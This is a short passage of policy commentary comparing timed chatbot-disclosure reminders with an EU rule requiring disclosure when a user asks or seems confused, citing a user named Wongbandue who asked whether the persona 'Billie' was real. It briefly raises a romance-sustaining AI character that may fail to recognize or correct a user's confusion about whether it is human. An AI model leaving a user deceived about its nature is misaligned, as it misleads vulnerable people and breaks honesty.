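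Laestadius objects to reminders for people who knowingly seek out a chatbot. Her objection doesn't apply to someone like Wongbandue, who asked whether Billie was real because he didn't know. Reminders on a timer go to both kinds of user. The EU's requirement to disclose when a person asks or seems confused is better targeted, but it relies on the system to recognize confusion, and a character built to keep a romance going may be poor at that.
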